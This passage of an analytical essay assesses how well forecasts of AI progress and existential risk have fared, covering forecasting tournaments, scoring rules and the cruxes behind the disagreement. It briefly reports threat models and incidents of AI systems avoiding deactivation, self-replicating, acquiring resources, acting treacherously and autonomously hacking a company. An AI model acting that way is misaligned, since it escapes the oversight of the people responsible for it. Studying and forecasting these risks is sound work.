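Finally, researchers should survey the same people again. If a new sample gives different answers, it can be hard to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, included an early attempt to resurvey people who had answered in 2016. LEAP does this routinely. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level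 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15 percent of participants had raised their ratings by more than a full level and 11 percent had lowered theirs by more than a full level. Two separate samples would have shown only the small rise in the average.

Some of those movements may be noise, since few people remember exactly what they answered nine months earlier. Researchers could measure the noise by repeating a question after a week, when little has happened. They could also combine the two methods by asking people how a particular result would change their estimate, then asking for the estimate again once the result is in. Someone who said they would become much more worried if AI began to speed up its own development, but who kept the same estimate after seeing this happen, was probably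 relying on some other premise.

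## Forecasts compared with what happened

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. One surprise like this doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because someone who gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one to happen. Judging forecasters requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

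### How to score a forecast

The usual rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Chance given to Olympiad gold | Error, since it happened | Error if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 percent (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6 percent (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50 percent (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10 percent chance gets an expected score of 0.09 by forecasting 10 percent, and a worse 0.10 by forecasting zero.

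The score can hide differences between small probabilities, though. The experts' error was only slightly smaller than the superforecasters', but the experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability. In Bayesian terms, this is a likelihood ratio in the experts' favor, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now trust the experts' view noticeably more.

Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions, and some questions are unsuitable for scoring. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that pooled forecasts from superforecasters had errors about a quarter smaller than those from ordinary participants, but warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions. People could argue for years over whether they have lost control of AI, whereas a question about who won a medal is easy to check.

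### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. They worked in teams and wrote explanations meant to persuade each other. According to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers planned questions about the next three years, the next ten, and 30 years or more ahead. Rewards for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters, so the organizers also tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

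The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups differed most about AI, and four months of discussion changed few minds. The experts were an unusual sample, since about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

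By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. This table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
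| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because rapid improvement in language models probably explains all of them. Together they must therefore favor the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. On both subjects, the specialists expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI specialists' better record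 may partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from one's own field.

Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

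The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An average over such questions can reward the wrong forecaster. If only one of 20 possible dramatic events happens, a rule that gives each of them no chance scores 0.05 on average. A forecaster who gives the real one 60 percent and each of the others 25 percent gets a worse score, 0.07, even though the rule missed the only event that happened.

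Forecasters had underestimated AI before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and a follow-up about progress by 2023. It reports that the forecasters underestimated progress both times and that AI experts underestimated it even more. In the tournament, however, the experts did better than the superforecasters, so neither group has been consistently more accurate.

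Experts don't always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asked about 32 specific milestones, and judges that on the whole the researchers got the pace "just right" up to 2023.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The tournament's most important result for the dispute over AI is that participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The correlations were close to zero for every risk the institute examined, and none was statistically significant.

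Outsiders can't wait for the outcome to decide whose p(doom) to believe, so the obvious substitute is accuracy on nearer questions. The tournament did not show that either the most worried or the least worried participants were more accurate on those questions, so it gives no reason to move toward either group's estimates of the long-range risk.

This may be because worried and unworried people expected similar things in the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term developments in AI than about its risks. Two people who make the same forecast get the same score whatever happens, so we can't use their scores to tell which of them is right about 2100.

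Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views and worry less about accuracy when nobody will be able to embarrass them. The same explanation could apply to people who give tiny probabilities, since a superforecaster who says 1 percent by 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment as an activist who says 90 percent.

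The lack of a correlation also doesn't show that no link exists. Luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions, particularly when only a few of them concern AI, and this could hide a modest relationship. Even a clear link might not hold for forecasts about the end of the century, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a couple of years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who worked on the tournament's methods, had warned about this before it began. They wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters in this field get slow feedback and lack good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes.

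### Forecasts for 2025

People who review old predictions can easily make forecasters look good or bad by choosing which predictions to include. Epoch AI largely avoided this problem in its review of forecasts for 2025, because the AI Digest newsletter had fixed the questions in advance and Epoch AI reported the results for all of them.

The 421 respondents were self-selected. Most came through the newsletter or its posts on X, and they were much more worried than AI researchers in general. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10 percent chance of causing an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

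| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
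| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. Results from o3, an OpenAI model that raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent around the time of the survey, may have helped them on mathematics and software. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks they erred partly because some of them ignored the existing trend and just judged the test to be hard, and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores.

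The respondents were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

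As in the tournament, people's broader views made little difference to their scores. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects AGI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away because he thinks benchmarks reveal less about real progress.

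### Predictions from 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but were still too cautious. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

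Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

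Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after he knew the results, and many of them are his own. He may have favored big surprises because they make better reading than accurate guesses. Vanity is probably a smaller problem, since he is open about his mistakes. His "almost everyone" also leaves out some people who did well. Several months before Todd made his FrontierMath forecast, the AI Digest's respondents had predicted a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, which was a year sooner than his forecast and almost exactly right.

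Todd also found that some cautious forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

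### Company leaders

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He says a reader would have done quite well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

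- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's earlier forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

The two assessments differ partly because they treat lateness differently. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as close to correct. The Ledger also records what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims about near dates are especially likely to fail. We therefore can't infer from one hit in five how often company leaders are right.

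Todd's allowance for delay is too generous if forecasters keep moving the date back. A reader commenting on his 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, points out that Amodei said in 2023 that something like AGI was two or three years away, and said the same 20 months later. A forecast that is repeatedly pushed back never looks very wrong when someone checks it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, agrees that Amodei was too optimistic about the date, but says far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction.

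It is better to publish a fixed set of predictions every year and grade all of them. The State of AI Report has done this since 2018 and has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its own staff do the grading. The totals also don't show how likely each prediction seemed at the time, which matters because a 48 percent hit rate would be excellent for unlikely predictions but poor for very likely ones.

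### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that describes an imagined future year by year. He foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of AI agents that check each other's work, and AI assistants in 2026. He also expected AI to have no effect on GDP growth by 2026.

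Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Kokotajlo accepted several errors. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He had also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. His largest error was probably about AI propaganda, which he had expected to divide Americans into groups with separate versions of the internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he says the effect of propaganda is hard to measure.

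*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded all 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Nineteen predictions were fully correct, but the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The grading is subjective, and the reviewer changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Still, grading every prediction is much fairer than grading only the famous ones.

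People reread Kokotajlo's essay in 2026 because so much of its scenario came true, while they have forgotten other scenarios that failed. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his judgment because it became well known before anyone could tell whether it was right. Lifland and Kokotajlo reviewed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

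That is close for such an aggressive scenario, although the figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones first, gives 75 to 84 percent on the February data. The parts that came true were also easier to predict. An accurate account of 2025 is only modest evidence for the parts still in the future, such as the intelligence explosion and the superintelligence that turns on people. Kokotajlo says that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than his earlier essay did, so it should be harder to get right.

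### What the results say about the premises

The scored forecasts mainly support people who expected AI's capabilities to grow quickly. They weaken doubts about transformative AI that rested on slow progress in mathematics, programming or computer use. They weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less, because the two already accepted that capabilities would keep rising.

The scored forecasts provide almost no evidence about AI's goals. An AI system is equally likely to win a gold medal in mathematics whether it is an obedient tool or is waiting for a chance to act on other goals. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did make one relevant prediction, that safety researchers would set up situations in which AI could gain by treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. Collier notes that this happened often in 2025, but the essay didn't predict which side of the argument would be right.

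We learn equally little about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Most participants in the tournament, including many who were far more worried about 2100, thought an existential catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely. Nearly all of them therefore expected that none would have happened by now.

AI companies have earned much more than most forecasters expected, which is some evidence that firms adopt the technology quickly. But revenue of $100 billion a year would be only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, even if it all came from American customers. Kokotajlo and many skeptics both correctly expected no visible effect on growth by 2026, so this result doesn't favor either side. Their forecasts diverge in later years.

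### Questions that resolve in 2030

Several of the tournament's AI questions resolve in 2030, and some of them concern the economy directly:

- whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists
- when the first publicly known advanced AI system appeared
- how much the United States spends on computer research and development
- what share of people in the OECD's richer countries are working or looking for work
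- what share of US GDP comes from software and information services

Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he says yes, their squared errors will be 0.98 and 0.83, but the experts will gain much more credit than that difference reflects, because they gave the event nine times the chance. If he says no, both errors will be below 0.01 and the result will barely separate the groups. The answer also depends on one philosopher's judgment of a disputed term.

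The figures on work and GDP are better tests of the normal-technology position. A sharp fall in the share of people working, or a large rise in software's share of the economy, would be hard to reconcile with its prediction that AI's effects will take decades. Small changes would count against accelerationists who expect an economic transformation this decade, but not those who expect it later.

The institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. This is a better test than the one in 2025 because the expectations of people who disagree about AI have had more time to diverge. The institute plans to compare accuracy again in 2050.

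## Questions that would change each side's mind

Instead of waiting until 2030 or 2050, researchers can ask people what would change their minds. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger question. More exactly, let *U* be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let *C* be an event that people can check sooner. *C* is a crux for someone if they would give *U* a different probability after learning that *C* had happened than after learning that it hadn't.

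Even a question about an alarming event may not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. One forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of forecasts, gave a 15 percent chance that AI would help carry out at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent whether or not this happened.

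### An invented example

Suppose a concerned person and a skeptic agree on a warning sign to watch for.

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 30% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if it appears | 34% | 0.66% |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 14% | 0.06% |
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row follows from the other three. For the concerned person, 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14 = 20. Her present forecast is the average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She may think her estimate will probably fall, but then the possible rise has to be larger than the fall. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would have a reason to raise it now.

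A skeptic in the project described below revised their forecast because of this rule. They said there was about a 50 percent chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that the forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The rule also limits how far the two people in the example can expect to converge. They start 19.9 points apart. The gap grows to 33.3 points if the sign appears and shrinks to 13.9 if it doesn't. The expected gap depends on which person's odds of the sign appearing we use.

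| Chance of the sign | Expected gap afterwards |
|---|---|
| 30 percent (the concerned person's) | 19.8 points |
| 20 percent (in between) | 17.8 points |
| 10 percent (the skeptic's) | 15.9 points |

The concerned person expects her own estimate to stay the same on average and the skeptic's to rise only from 0.12 to 0.24 percent. The skeptic expects her estimate to fall to 16 percent. Almost all the expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely the sign is. If they thought it equally likely, they would expect the gap between their estimates to stay the same. People can expect a crux to bring them closer together only if they already forecast it differently.

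### Two measures of a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about *U* from the answer. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much closer together the answer should bring two people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), build both from a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

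*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

with logarithms to base 10. If a person gives *C* the chance *c*, and their forecast of *U* is *u* now, *u*₁ if *C* happens and *u*₀ if it doesn't, then

VOI = *c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*).

The institute chose logarithms because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. In the invented example, the VOI is 0.0107 for the concerned person and 0.0003 for the skeptic, whose figure is tiny because someone so sure of the answer has little left to learn. To allow for this, the institute also divides each figure by the value of knowing for certain whether *U* will happen. The sign provides 4.9 percent of that value for the concerned person and 8.1 percent for the skeptic, so the skeptic would learn a larger share of what they could learn.

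For two people with forecasts *a* and *b*, disagreement is the distance measured both ways, *J*(*a*, *b*) = *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). Then

VOD = *J*(*a*, *b*) − [*w* × *J*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *w*) × *J*(*a*₀, *b*₀)],

where *w* is a compromise between their chances for *C*, obtained by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds of 3:7 and 1:9 give a *w* of about 18 percent. Disagreement in the example is 0.461 now and 0.391 in expectation, so the VOD is 0.070, or 15 percent of the disagreement. A positive VOD marks a *convergent* crux. A negative one marks a *divergent* crux, whose answer should drive the pair further apart.

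### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would move them. In April and May 2023 the institute ran one on AI risk with 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

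Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each summarized the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on most of these questions and about an hour each on four.

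The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Another went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe, so it excluded those futures.

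Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the groups disagree.

| Hypothesis | What they found |
|---|---|
| The groups haven't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| They expect different things by 2030 | Explains only a small part |
| They expect different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They have different worldviews that go beyond AI | Seems true, but the evidence is preliminary |

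Each group could list the other's main arguments, which is evidence that they didn't misunderstand each other. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position leaves out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is strange because the claim mirrors the skeptics' favorite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The skeptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

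### The best crux they found

The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

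In the pair in the middle of the ranking, Yael, a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9 percent. She would raise it to 30.5 if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4 if it didn't. Blake, a skeptic, started at 0.20 percent and would hardly move. The institute calculates that the answer should close 5.35 percent of their disagreement, which it describes as about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. But the 5.35 percent is measured on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the same forecasts imply that the gap would shrink by 4.6 percent, to about 21.7 points. By Yael's own odds that METR would find the abilities, the gap shouldn't shrink at all on average.

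Most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned side becoming slightly less worried if METR did not find the abilities. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR did find them, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance of that.

Other questions would matter a great deal to only one side. These are the groups' median answers, which may come from different people.

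| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned, skeptic) | Concerned estimate if yes, if no | Skeptical estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
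| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be reasonable, since if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. But it makes a poor shared test. The question about alignment researchers was the most divergent of all, because it would change the concerned group's views but not those of most skeptics.

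None of these numbers is very reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, with only 11 people in each group, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. The answers were also unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the risk to 37 percent. When participants had an hour to think, the median was 17 percent, which was lower than their median estimate if the disasters didn't happen. Some concerned participants also said new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the response to GPT-4.

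A single question is unlikely to settle the matter between groups that disagree this much, though there might be a much better crux that nobody thought of. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance that it will ever rise above 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

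### What the two sides expect in the long run

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics' median was 90 percent and the concerned group's 88. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main drivers of the disagreement about what would follow:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond people in every relevant domain
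- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics who explained their later dates expected some important tasks to keep needing people and robots to lag behind software, and they thought companies or governments might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

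The two groups' forecasts are much closer over 1,000 years. This table gives the median probability each group assigned to a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

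The concerned group seems to think that people will mostly be safe if they get through this century, while the skeptics see a lasting danger. The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40 percent, not 30, because the institute took each median separately. The set also combines very different futures. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12 percent and the skeptics' was 0.02 percent. Also, nobody has shown that they can forecast as far ahead as 3023.

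The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Another commenter on the institute's summary thinks this difference comes more from the positions than from the people who hold them, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. A third replied that this doesn't help the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade skilled forecasters is probably not good enough. I think both are right, but the failure to persuade the skeptics is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because they may have set too high a bar for any argument of that kind.

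### Growth, and the earlier tournament

The 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe had already shown that argument alone does little to resolve the disagreement. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. The two groups' estimates for explosive economic growth also differed by a factor of ten.

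The 2023 participants also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2 percent. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, but they did not split into the same two groups. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that very powerful AI had arrived, others as a sign that people had managed to control it. Economists and AI researchers could therefore settle their argument about growth without settling the one about danger.

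The collaboration also produced *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), an article in Risk Analysis with a subtitle about the limits of the method. Opponents in other fields have done somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the result, while the AI participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

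### Which of the 2023 questions have answers

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events have already overtaken some of them.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | A tie in the closest comparison so far |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | Looks unlikely |
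| A developer disables an expensive AI after it seeks power | Perhaps partly met |
| METR finds the three dangerous abilities | Open until the end of 2030 |

The mathematics question asked whether prompts to an AI system would produce the key pieces of a solution. Its list included the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *anaguma's Shortform*, anaguma (2024) relays a mathematician's account that an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Both groups had said that this question would hardly affect them. The median skeptic would go from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group would become slightly less worried. By their own account, one of the major achievements of 2026 was almost useless as a crux. The institute could now ask the same 22 people whether they reacted as they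 had predicted.

The five alignment researchers include Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. Soares's estimate is now above 95 percent, so he can't have halved it. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These views don't suggest that he is becoming less worried, though neither is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If neither man halves his estimate, all three of the other researchers would have to halve theirs.

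The question about power-seeking lists autonomous hacking among the behaviors that count. Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, presents METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This case would make the answer "yes" only if OpenAI also tried to disable or destroy the system after such behavior and the system cost at least $10 million to develop.

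An intrusion of this kind doesn't answer the METR question by itself, because the question requires all three abilities. The question's wording may also cause problems in 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong argued that one interpretation sets a far harder test than the other criteria, a task that would take a team of human engineers.

### The joint statement of November 2025

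The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups had a similar experience to the tournament's forecasters. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement that both groups revised until they could sign it. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

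Much of it depends on *strong AGI*, both groups' term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if it arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

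A year later, the shared predictions have had mixed fortunes.

| Shared prediction | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course. On RE-Bench, which they name, AI had passed an expert's score by the end of 2025 |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Plausible so far. The best models still fail easy questions when they have to be right every time |
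| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Under strain. METR puts Anthropic's recent pace at around twice its earlier rate |
| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | Doubtful, if mathematics counts as science |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo no longer agrees |

The first two are weak predictions because they were stated only as possibilities. If the fourth failed, it is the most interesting failure, because both groups expected too little. Two camps can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that a forecast is sound.

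The statement contains something close to a crux for the normal-technology side. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves itself in a repeating cycle. Whether AI will achieve this is the right kind of question by the rule in the invented example, because the two groups give it very different odds. METR's finding is a first, partial answer and should shift Narayanan and Kapoor's view somewhat, though a doubling of speed at one company is still far from a cycle that removes every outside limit.

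The two groups also found they could agree on policy. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep AI from controlling critical systems. They think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and they want companies to tell the public quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most informative, which shows how far companies are from doing this.

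### Kokotajlo and Erdil

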